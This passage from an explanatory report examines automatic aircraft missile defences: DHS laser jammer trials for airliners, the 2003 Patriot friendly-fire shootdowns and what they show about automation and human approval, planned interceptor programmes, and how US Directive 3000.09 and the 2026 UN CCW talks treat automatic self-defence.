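|---|---|---|
| Operating hours between failures | At least 3,000, ideally 4,500 | About 1,000 in 2006, still far too few in 2008 |
| False alarms | One per million flight hours | None published |
| Price of the 1,000th system | $1 million | Within reach of at least one maker in 2006 |
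| Running cost | $300 per flight | Missed in 2006 |
| Weight | Under 363 kg, ideally 227 kg | 227 kg for Guardian |
| Added drag | No more than 1% | Under 1% for Guardian, according to its maker |

In late 2007, testers in New Mexico evaluated the two jamming systems by firing 29 missiles at a cable car carrying heat sources arranged like the engines of a Boeing 747. DHS reported that the tests met their objectives and that both systems could protect airliners "with some limitations". It did not publish how many missiles each system defeated.

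Guardian also flew on nine FedEx cargo aircraft in normal service, for 10,000 hours over 4,500 flights, according to FlightGlobal. All were domestic flights, because the government did not yet allow the technology out of the country. All six suspected attacks on large jets had happened abroad. James Tuttle, who then ran the programme, told the trade magazine Avionics (2006) that having to remove the equipment for international flights "kind of defeats the purpose".

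Poor reliability was the biggest failing. Military jammers needed repair or refurbishment after about 300 hours. An air force can accept that, but an airliner flies 10 to 12 hours a day and would reach 300 hours in about four weeks. Over 20 years, one airliner's jammer would need about 270 repairs at that rate, 80 if it lasted 1,000 hours between repairs, and 27 if it met the DHS minimum.

### False alarms across a whole fleet

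The DHS false alarm target may look excessively strict compared with military practice. Hovland's illustrative rate for a military aircraft was one false alarm every two hours, 500,000 times the DHS target rate.

The size of the fleet explains the difference. About 3,600 large US airliners, each flying 11 hours a day, fly some 14 million hours a year. At Hovland's rate, they would raise about 20,000 false alarms a day. Even at the DHS target, they would raise about 14 a year, or about 145 for each real attack if terrorists attacked one of these aircraft every ten years.

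Jamming in response to a false alarm does little harm, but moving the turret wears it, and FlightGlobal expected the false alarm rate to strongly affect maintenance bills. On an airliner, a false alert to the ground could do far more damage than the laser, because controllers who believed that someone was shooting at airliners might divert flights or close an airport. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, estimated that a one-day shutdown of US air traffic after an attack would cost the economy $1.4 billion.

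Tuttle told Avionics that an automatic signal alone would not give controllers enough information to know how to respond. One idea was to send infrared pictures from the aircraft to a DHS command centre, where people could check whether there had been an attack. The jammer would still respond automatically to the warning sensor within seconds, but a person would make decisions with larger consequences, such as whether to close an airport. This arrangement is sensible because closing an airport a minute later does not make the laser less effective.

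The trial could not have shown that either system met the false alarm target. If Guardian had raised no false alarms in 10,000 flight hours, its makers could have been 95% confident only that the rate was below one in about 3,300 hours. Across the whole fleet, that rate would allow a dozen false alarms a day. Demonstrating a rate of one in a million hours would have taken about 3 million hours without a false alarm.

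Public accounts of the trial do not include a count. In 2006, DHS asked the Federation of American Scientists to take an interim report off its website because it contained data on the prototypes' performance and reliability, and the federation agreed. Such secrecy is reasonable for equipment that has to stop an attacker, but it left airlines and the public to argue about a system whose most important civilian drawback they could not measure.

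### What protection would cost and who would pay

Estimates of the cost differed enormously. The table puts three of them on the same 20-year basis.

| Estimate | Aircraft | Cost over 20 years | Per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northrop Grumman, 2008 | 4,000 | At most $4 billion | Under $1 million |
| RAND, 2005 | 6,800 | About $53 billion | About $8 million |
| DHS, made public in 2010 | 3,600 | $43.3 billion | About $12 million |

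The Air Transport Association put the cost higher still, at $100 billion to $150 billion over the life of the programme, according to PBS's *Defending the Sky*.

Northrop Grumman also put the cost at $1 per passenger, according to Satellite Today's *Northrop Ends Test Of Missile-Thwarting System On Civilian Planes* (2008). This does not match its figure of less than $1 million per aircraft. For an airliner that carries 150 passengers on each of four flights a day, $1 per passenger would come to more than $4 million over 20 years. Both of the company's figures are well below the DHS estimate, and the company had a financial interest in selling the systems. The Air Transport Association had the opposite interest, since its members might have had to buy them.

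Whether the expense was worthwhile depends on how often an attack would succeed and how much it would cost, as in Hovland's analysis of flares. RAND put the loss of an airliner and its passengers at about $1 billion, and the wider economic damage at about $15 billion. At $16 billion per attack, a $43.3 billion programme would pay for itself if it prevented an attack about every seven years. If the damage came only from a one-day shutdown, it would have to prevent almost one a year. RAND estimated the cost of a month-long shutdown at $70.7 billion, in which case preventing a single attack in 20 years would be enough.

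The case for lasers therefore depended heavily on how the public and the government would react to a crash. All these figures assume that the jammer stops every missile, so they overstate its value. Charles Peña of the Cato Institute, a think tank, thought that a government with a $2.4 trillion budget could find the money for the lasers. RAND recommended waiting, because the equipment might not work against newer missiles. DHS found no credible intelligence of a planned attack on US airliners, and Costin's list of notable attacks up to 2007 contains none in the United States.

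People also disagreed about who should pay. An air force buys jammers to protect its own crews and aircraft, and the defence budget covers repairs. An airline would have to maintain equipment that defends against attacks aimed at the country whose flag its aircraft carry. The Air Transport Association and the international pilots' federation argued that governments should bear the cost. Tuttle said airlines also did not want the responsibility of operating the equipment, or the extra weight and drag.

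American airline pilots did not all support the jammers. In 2006 their union suggested making airliners better able to survive a hit, for example with backup controls that steer by engine thrust. The DHL crew had done this manually over Baghdad.

Northrop Grumman disbanded its civilian Guardian team in 2008, after the FedEx flights. The following year, the Obama administration requested no more money for testing. In *Shot down*, Magnuson quotes a congressional staffer who complained that DHS had started with the military's solution instead of asking how best to protect airliners. Tuttle replied that Congress had wanted something soon, and that only the lasers could be ready within a few years. The programme had cost $276 million by the time DHS reported its final results, and DHS did not put the systems into regular airline service.

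The Guardian pod returned to military work when the Air Force tested it on refuelling tankers. Air Mobility Command quoted an official who was pleased to have nearly 24,000 operating hours of experience from the civil trial.

### Protected civil aircraft in 2026

The idea of protecting every airliner returned in July 2014, after a missile destroyed a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine. Two US legislators asked the government to study anti-missile devices for passenger jets, according to the Associated Press' *Lawmakers Push for Airline Anti-Missile Device Study* (2014). However, a laser made to confuse heat-seeking missiles would not have stopped the large radar-guided missile that brought down that aircraft at cruising height.

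Since then, protection has spread mainly to aircraft whose owners are willing to pay for it. In June 2026, The Yeshiva World's *Israeli Defense Firms Supplied Defensive Systems for Saudi and Qatari Aircraft* reported that three aircraft in the Qatari royal fleet, two Boeing 747s and an Airbus A340, carried Elbit's C-MUSIC. The outlet is minor, but it cites public records and US defence contracts. These owners have more reason to buy the system than an ordinary airline does, because their passengers are more likely to be targeted and the people protected are the ones who pay.

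According to *Global 7500 Gets Missile Defense Certification* (Ryan, 2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency approved the installation of an infrared missile protection system on the Bombardier Global 7500, a long-range business jet, in October 2026. Twenty years earlier, Switzerland had threatened to ground El Al's airliners for carrying flares. An installation approval mainly concerns whether the aircraft remains safe to fly with the equipment on board, so it is not evidence of how well the system stops missiles or how often it raises false alarms.

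## When the automatic response is a weapon

The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, follows much the same steps as an automatic flare dispenser. A sensor detects an object, a computer classifies it by rules people wrote earlier, and the system responds quickly, but Patriot fires a missile rather than a flare. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

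### How a Tornado came to look like a missile

Late on 22 March 2003, British time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit it. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

The British Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), traces the mistake to how Patriot identifies missiles. The battery's computer compared each object's flight profile and other characteristics with stored criteria. As the Tornado descended, it met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions.

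The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when they saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They checked it with their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Tornado did not answer. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and they launched.

People therefore approved this shot, and they followed their rules of engagement, which allowed the battery to defend itself. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story.

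A shoulder-fired missile takes five seconds to arrive from 2 km away. A minute would have been long enough to save the Tornado, because its path was about to change. The British board of inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had delayed firing on it.

### What the inquiry blamed

American officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed IFF transponder. The British board agreed that the transponder had a fault, most likely a power loss that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested it before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. The crew had a procedure for returning without IFF, but they could not use it because they did not know the transponder had failed.

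The board considered this one of several contributory factors. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, also singled out the broad missile criteria and weak rules of engagement.

Patriot's programmers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board wanted much narrower criteria that matched the known threat from Iraq. The Army took a similar step in 2005, when it shortened the threat list for its helicopter missile warner while trying to reduce false alarms. The people who set Patriot's criteria, like those who write a mission data file, had made much of the decision long before the crew saw a symbol.

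The crew also had little information to check the computer against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no data link of their own and reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. They had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, though these would not have helped if the Tornado's transponder had lost power completely. The planners who wrote the return procedures for Ali Al Salem had also not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

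The crew's training made them less likely to question the symbol. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory study, Hawley (2007) found that a series of tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying objects. The Army had neither fully corrected the problem in software nor covered it in operators' training.

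In the Illinois experiment, frequent false alarms made students slow to respond even to true ones. The Patriot crew, by contrast, trusted the alarm too much. A flare crew that trusts its alarm as much will waste some salvos, but at Hovland's rates, trusting it is usually the right policy.

### A launch order that nobody intended

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to gain more control over Patriot by keeping its launchers on standby. The computer could still track and classify targets automatically, but it could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready.

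Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how this safeguard failed in the second shootdown. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the launchers to be made ready to fire. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure.

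In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley considered this unfair because the director, unlike the board, did not know how the engagement would end.

A crew approved the shot at the Tornado, while an automatic engagement destroyed the F/A-18 when nobody intended to fire. Approval therefore does not prevent a mistake if the person approving has no independent evidence and has learned to accept the computer's classification. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The usual remedy is to have operators supervise the computer, but this is difficult to do well. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded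 the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the Pentagon, recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also acknowledged that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system. After the second shootdown, the Air Force had withdrawn Patriot's authority to fire even in self-defence and required crews to get specific approval from an Air Force controller. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for crews to get that approval, so the new rule practically took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles after the change.

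### Right in nine shots out of eleven

Of the 11 engagements US Patriot units made in the war, nine (82%) were against real ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft. In Hovland's example, only about 0.1% of flare releases are against real threats. A flare dispenser with Patriot's record would be extraordinarily good, but Hawley calls Patriot's fratricide rate unacceptable.

The threshold rule from the Norwegian example, p > C / (B + C), explains the difference. For Patriot, both the benefit of acting on a real alarm (B) and the harm from acting on a false one (C) can be large. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) estimate that failing to launch could lead to thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. With 1,000 lives for B and 10 for C, the threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1%. By this estimate, a crew should fire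 at a suspected ballistic missile even if it is probably something else.

But the Tornado's symbol was for an anti-radiation missile, which threatened the battery rather than a city or a base full of troops. Suppose such a missile would kill four soldiers on average if the crew held fire, and a mistaken shot would kill two airmen. The threshold is then 2/(4 + 2), or one in three. Four may be too high, since according to the MIT slides no Patriot crew had ever been killed in combat.

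The alarm was probably not that reliable. The Defense Science Board found that encrypted IFF worked very poorly, so a missing reply was weak evidence of an enemy. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days. If one sortie in 10,000 had both failed to reply and matched the missile criteria near a Patriot, there would have been about four false alarms during the war. For one alarm in three to be real, Iraq would have had to fire about two anti-radiation missiles at Patriot batteries. The Patriots' nine successful engagements were all against ballistic missiles.

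Unlike a helicopter crew under fire from close range, the Patriot crew could also have used part of its minute to watch the track for more evidence. Waiting would have carried some risk if the missile had been real, but with a threshold as high as one in three, the extra evidence was probably worth that risk.

### Missiles that would protect aircraft

Several American programmes have studied interceptors that an aircraft would fire at an incoming missile. Engineers call this a hard kill, because it destroys the missile instead of confusing it. Flares and jammers have to suit the missile's seeker, but an interceptor should work against any kind of guidance. Kevin Stamey, who manages the US Air Force's tanker and transport programmes, described it as a last line of protection, according to The War Zone's *Mini Missiles Used To Shoot Down Incoming Missiles Eyed For USAF Tanker*.

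The Air Force Research Laboratory's Miniature Self-Defense Munition became public in 2015. The laboratory wanted a very agile missile about a metre long, a third the length of a Sidewinder air-to-air missile, with a cheap seeker that emits nothing. It would destroy its target by hitting it, without an explosive warhead. Raytheon won a contract in July 2020 worth up to $375 million to develop a version ready for flight tests by October 2023, according to The War Zone's *Tiny Missile Interceptor To Defend Aircraft Against Enemy Missile Attacks Moves Forward*. Sandboxx News' *Air Force wants to arm cargo and tanker aircraft against missiles*, from 2026, found no public news of the project after that contract.

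The Navy's study was at an earlier stage. The Naval Air Systems Command's *Wide Body Aircraft Hard Kill Self Protection Countermeasure System* (2018) asked companies for ideas on protecting large aircraft from long-range missiles. The Navy wanted the system to carry enough interceptors for 4 to 10 kills, either inside the aircraft or in a pod weighing up to about 1,300 kg. The notice did not commit the Navy to buying anything, and The War Zone's *Navy eyes hard kill defenses for transport tanker and possibly unmanned escort* reported that the Navy had no formal plans to buy such a system.

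In 2026, the Air Force proposed a broader programme called Large Aircraft Survivability Systems (LASS), which would give tankers and transports their own sensors, processors and interceptors or jammers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Arm Tanker, Cargo Aircraft with Active Defenses* reports that the service requested $68 million for fiscal year 2027 and plans to spend $508 million by 2031. The House Armed Services Committee thought this was too slow and used its draft defence bill to ask the service what it would take to have a first active system in use by the end of 2031, according to the magazine's *Lawmakers Want USAF to Move Faster in Arming Tankers with Active Defenses*.

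| Project | What it would stop | Public status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Miniature Self-Defense Munition | Air-to-air and surface-to-air missiles | No public news since the 2020 contract |
| Navy hard-kill study | Long-range missiles aimed at large aircraft | Request for ideas in 2018, with no plan to buy |
| LASS | Missiles and drones aimed at tankers and transports | Early funding requested for 2027 |
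| Rafael's helicopter system | Rocket-propelled grenades | Demonstrated in 2012 |

The Israeli manufacturer Rafael adapted its helicopter system from one that protects armoured vehicles. In a test, the system intercepted a rocket-propelled grenade, which flares cannot stop.

### Who would fire the interceptor

No public document makes clear who would authorise a launch in any of these American projects. The budget text for LASS comes closest, stating that "processors will decide what threat is inbound" and which aircraft it is attacking, and then choose the best way to defeat it. In the dispenser manufacturer's scheme, this covers recognising the threat and selecting the response, but not the release. The sensors would also show the crew what is around the aircraft, which could help a crew member approve a launch or merely keep the crew informed while the computer fires. The Naval Air Systems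 Command asked companies how long detection, tracking and interception would take, and did not mention a step for human approval.

The time available to approve a launch would depend on the threat. If a sensor detects a long-range missile 30 km away, closing at 1 km per second, the crew has up to 30 seconds, less the time the interceptor needs to reach the missile. A person could approve a launch in that time. The response to a grenade fired from a few hundred metres would have to be automatic.

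Interceptors are also expensive. Even the relatively cheap interceptor used by Israel's ground-based Iron Dome costs at least $40,000, according to The War Zone. At Hovland's rate of one false alarm every two hours, an aircraft that fired one such missile at each alarm would waste at least $20,000 per flying hour. A designer would therefore want a more reliable alarm for interceptors than for flares, even if stray interceptors never hurt anyone.

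### Firing back at the launch site

A missile warner that detects a launch also indicates roughly where the missile came from. An aircraft could in principle use this direction to aim a weapon at the gunner. The aim would be imprecise, since an error of one degree at 3 km moves the point on the ground by about 50 metres, which in a town could mean hitting the wrong house.

In Patriot's third fratricide incident in Iraq, a battery mistakenly tracked a US F-16, and the pilot attacked the battery's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Defense Science Board explains that the battery appeared to be an enemy missile system. Nobody was hurt. Better detection would not have prevented the mistake, because the radar really was tracking the F-16 and the pilot did not know whose radar it was.

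Return fire against a gunner needs automation less than flares do. It can only prevent another shot, at this aircraft or a later one, and cannot stop the missile already in the air, so a few seconds' delay matters less. The delay may let the gunner escape or reload, but it also gives the crew time to look for a smoke trail or ask troops on the ground.

### The same alarm with different responses

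In Hovland's example, a helicopter carries ten people and one in a thousand of its missile alarms is real. With Hovland's figures, releasing flares saves 8.1 lives on average when an alarm is real and loses about 0.00033 when it is false. The one-in-a-thousand chance that an alarm is real is therefore well above the threshold for releasing flares, which is one in 25,000.

Suppose the helicopter instead fires a missile at the apparent launch site in a town. If the alarm is real, this saves one life on average by preventing later attacks. If it is false, the missile kills one bystander on average. Firing therefore saves more lives than it takes only if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1/(1 + 1), or one in two. The chance here is one in 1,000, which is 500 times too low. Over 1,000 such alarms, return fire would save one life and kill 999 people, whereas flares would save about eight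 lives and cause about a third of a death.

The conclusion does not depend on the exact numbers. If return fire saved ten lives each time instead of one, the threshold would be one in 11, still about 90 times the probability that this alarm is real. With the original numbers, a crew would need other evidence about 1,000 times more likely with a real gunner than with a false alarm to justify firing, and seeing the launch might be enough.

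Not every weapon needs a near-certain alarm. An interceptor is aimed at a missile, not a person, and if there is no missile, it will usually hit nothing. Suppose a helicopter carries six interceptors instead of six salvos of flares, and they work equally well. The expected loss from wasting one is then the same 0.00033 lives. Over an empty sea, one false launch in 10,000 might also kill somebody, which raises the expected loss to 0.00043. In crowded airspace, one in 100 might hit another aircraft with five people on board, which adds 0.05.

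| Response | Lives saved if the alarm is real | Lives lost if it is false | Alarm must be real at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flares over open country | 8.1 | 0.00033 | 1 time in 25,000 |
| Interceptor over an empty sea | 8.1 | 0.00043 | 1 time in 19,000 |
| Interceptor in crowded airspace | 8.1 | 0.05 | 1 time in 160 |
| Return fire in a desert | 1 | 0.02 | 1 time in 50 |
| Return fire in a town | 1 | 1 | 1 time in 2 |

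(The desert figure assumes that one mistaken shot in 50 kills a bystander. The table does not count the gunner's life.)

If only one alarm in a thousand is real, it makes sense to fire the interceptor over the sea but not in crowded airspace. Flares can also cause harm, as the fire at Warren Grove showed, so whether a response is called a decoy or a weapon is a poor guide to how reliable the alarm must be.

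The loss of the F/A-18 shows that the danger to other aircraft is real. In Hawley's account, the Patriot missile that destroyed it was also designed to hit its target directly. It flew towards a ballistic missile that did not exist, switched on its seeker as it approached, and detected the fighter. An interceptor with a seeker can therefore turn a false alarm into an attack on whatever is nearby. A small, short-range missile would reach fewer aircraft than a Patriot, but a tanker often has fighters flying close beside it.

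Friendly aircraft are still at risk where forces are defending themselves against missiles. In December 2024, the US Navy shot down one of its own F/A-18s over the Red Sea while trying to intercept missiles fired from Yemen. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that another US aircraft's targeting error forced an F-16 pilot to eject on 4 December 2026, after Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area. That finding is preliminary, and neither case is known to have involved automatic firing.

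## How US policy and the UN talks treat automatic self-defence

If the US military armed its tankers with interceptors that could fire without the crew, the main policy governing them would be Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The current public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced the November 2012 version. It was the first major update in ten years, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) by Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS, who led the working group that drafted the original.

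A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so the 2023 text is the one to work from. A newer version may treat some of the cases below differently.

The directive does not name flares, chaff or laser jammers, and it mentions decoys only as one of the enemy measures that can make a weapon fail. Whether it covers an aircraft's countermeasures therefore depends on how its general definitions apply to them.

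### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", regardless of how sophisticated its software is. Such a system still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it, but the directive calls it operator-supervised. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, although the computer may find them, track them and time the shot.

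These terms do not match the labels on a dispenser's mode switch. The Chinook's SEMI setting releases flares without any action by the crew, so if the dispenser counted as a weapon, both SEMI and AUTO would be autonomous under the directive's definitions.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each engagement.

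Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need, which is how the Army and Navy have acquired much of their aircraft protection.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
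- supervised weapons that engage materiel (equipment) to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on crewed platforms or on installations with people in them
- supervised weapons that engage materiel to defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel

An exempt weapon must still meet the rest of the directive, which requires realistic testing, a legal review, trained operators and a clear way to switch the weapon off. The department's purchasing rules must also require each programme to record why its weapon qualifies, and commanders may not use the weapon outside the exemption without first getting approval.

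### Flares are probably not covered

The directive covers only weapon systems. It uses the definition in the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which is one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and services needed to use them. So the question becomes whether a flare is a weapon. In ordinary language it isn't, because it is not meant to damage anything. It also doesn't engage the missile in any obvious sense.

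US military doctrine makes this less certain. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual *Electronic Warfare* (2012) lists flares and infrared jammers as examples of defensive electronic attack. It treats electronic attack as a form of "fires", the military term for using weapons or other means to create an effect on a target. On that view, a dispenser in automatic mode does select and act against a target, the missile.

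The directive also excludes unguided munitions, which could include flares, but this exclusion is unlikely to cover the automatic system that fires them. The US Navy's Phalanx gun fires unguided bullets at incoming missiles, yet it is a standard example of a supervised autonomous weapon.

Whether an automatic flare dispenser counts as a weapon system makes little practical difference. If it does, it would fall under non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, though a burning object is arguably a poor example of non-kinetic force. A dispenser that the crew can switch off would probably also qualify as supervised defence of a crewed aircraft. Neither category needs senior review.

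### Laser jammers probably qualify as non-lethal force

A laser jammer fits the definition of an autonomous weapon better than a flare does, because its turret tracks a particular missile and directs energy at it without waiting for the crew. The exemption most likely to cover it is the one for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. The 2012 directive gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example of such force. The 2023 version dropped the example, but probably not to exclude jammers. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, found that the new directive did not radically change the old policy.

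The exemption applies only to force used in accordance with a separate directive on non-lethal weapons, which the department defines as weapons designed to incapacitate people or equipment while minimising deaths and permanent injuries. It is debatable whether a jammer belongs in this category, because it is designed to save the aircraft and the missile it diverts could still hurt people where it lands.

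This exemption does not require an operator to supervise the weapon. That matters for the Army's CIRCM jammer, which can start jamming before the crew hears an alarm. The pilots can switch the laser off in advance, but they can hardly supervise an engagement they don't know about, so CIRCM would have trouble qualifying as supervised defence. Its design may also conflict with the directive's general requirement for "transparent feedback on system status", unless the cockpit shows when the laser is firing.

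### Interceptors depend on what supervision means

An interceptor missile destroys its target by force, so the exemption for non-kinetic systems does not cover it. If a crew member selects the incoming missile and approves the launch, the system is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. A system that also has an automatic mode counts as autonomous, even if crews rarely use that mode.

An automatic interceptor would therefore have to qualify as supervised defence. A tanker under attack would meet most of the conditions, because the interceptor's target is a missile, there is little time, and people are on board. The exemption allows "networked" defence, so a drone flying beside the tanker could presumably fire the interceptor.

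The difficult condition is supervision, which requires that operators be able to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A crew might manage this against a long-range missile that is still 30 seconds away, but if a missile were fired from 1 km, they could stop only the later interceptors, not the first. It is unclear from the directive whether that is enough. A strict reading would exclude the fastest defences, which seem to be the ones the exemption was written for, so the drafters probably intended a looser reading. Under that reading, however, supervision would not prevent the first mistake, and a single mistaken Patriot launch killed the pilot of the F/A-18 in 2003.

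Limiting the exemption to "materiel" targets also does not rule out deaths, because an aircraft is materiel even with a crew inside. The 2012 directive let supervised weapons engage targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets", which likewise did not rule out killing people inside a target.

Automatic return fire at a gunner would almost certainly need senior review, because the missile has already left the launcher and the shot would not intercept the attack. Review would probably still be needed even if a lawyer argued that the target is the launcher, which is equipment, and not the person holding it.

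| Automatic response | Autonomous weapon? | Exempt from senior review? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flares or chaff | Probably not | Yes, if the directive applies at all | Whether a decoy is a weapon |
| Laser jammer | Probably | Probably, as non-lethal force | Whether it fits the policy on non-lethal weapons |
| Interceptor | Yes | Probably, if the crew supervises it | Whether anyone can supervise a launch within a second |
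| Return fire at a gunner | Yes | No | Whether the launcher counts as the target |

### How the Pentagon applies the directive

Outsiders have little evidence of how the department resolves such doubts. When DefenseScoop (2023), a trade news site, asked about the review process, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss any particular weapon. The department may already have ruled on interceptors or may never have considered them.

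The categories also depend partly on how the military chooses to use a weapon. According to a July 2026 article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use. The ALE-47 is similar. It can release flares with or without the crew's consent, depending on the switch and the software, so inspecting the hardware alone would not show which category applied.

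The CSIS paper proposes treating a whole "kill chain", the sequence from detecting a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. CSIS is concerned with software for attack, but a defensive aids suite has a similar sequence. If the Pentagon adopted the proposal, it would be harder to argue that the directive does not cover an automatic dispenser merely because a flare is harmless.

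Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. One weakness is that the directive is only policy, so an administration can rewrite it, as the June memorandum shows. Congress may put part of it into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its draft of the 2027 defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The matter was still open in October, when the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include robust limits. Enacting the human judgment requirement alone would change little for aircraft countermeasures, because it already applies to every weapon the directive covers.

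### The UN talks in November 2026

The main international talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a growing number of states and organisations want to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons. But the CCW works by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

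In 2023, the CCW's members asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair produced a working draft and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

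Before the experts' final session, Thibodeau (2026) wrote in *Expert Backgrounder* that it could be pivotal. On 4 September, the group adopted a report. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), complained that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but judged it good enough to start negotiating from.

The decision fell to a review conference in Geneva in November. Løvold (2026), who clearly favours a treaty, gives the fullest account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. Russia and the United States objected, and the majority gave up one phrase after another to secure their agreement. It replaced "protocol" with "instrument" and dropped a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia would not accept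 "negotiate", which was changed to "elaborate" at about 3:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the work will continue until 2028, and the experts are to recommend whether the text should have legal force. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW.

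### Whether the UN texts exempt self-defence

The November decision leaves open whether the instrument will cover automatic self-defence, because it does not define the instrument's scope. The earlier drafts better indicate what states might agree on. The working draft of May 2025 described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of one or more weapons and other components that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. That description does not distinguish between attack and defence, so it would include an automatic interceptor. It would include a flare dispenser only if a flare is a weapon, which is also unclear under the US directive.

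The experts kept revising the draft until September 2026, and agreement on wording may not mean agreement on substance. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

Some states have proposed definitions that would leave out aircraft countermeasures. In 2016, France said at the talks that supervised weapons and existing automatic systems should not count as lethal autonomous weapons. China's 2018 position paper limited the term to weapons that are lethal and that nobody can stop once they have started. Flares and jammers meet neither condition, and an interceptor with an off switch does not meet the second. Both positions are old, and China's definition is so narrow that it would exclude almost any weapon a military would want.

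The CCW already has one exemption that suits a laser jammer, although it is unrelated to autonomy. The convention's 1995 protocol bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but it does not cover blinding as an incidental effect of legitimate military lasers, including those used against optical equipment. Drafters of a protocol on autonomous weapons could likewise define the banned weapon by its intended target.

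### Does automatic defence set a precedent?

Defensive systems that act without waiting for a person have been in service for decades, and people disagree about what this implies for other weapons. Both sides mainly discuss systems that shoot down missiles and aircraft, and pay little attention to flares.

In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre counts at least 30 countries that use supervised autonomous weapons to defend ships, bases or vehicles. An incoming salvo may leave too little time for a person to approve each shot, but people nearby watch the system and can shut it down. The directive that Scharre helped to draft reflects this reasoning. Its exemption for crewed platforms is probably the clearest official sign that the US government regards fast automatic defence as acceptable and familiar.

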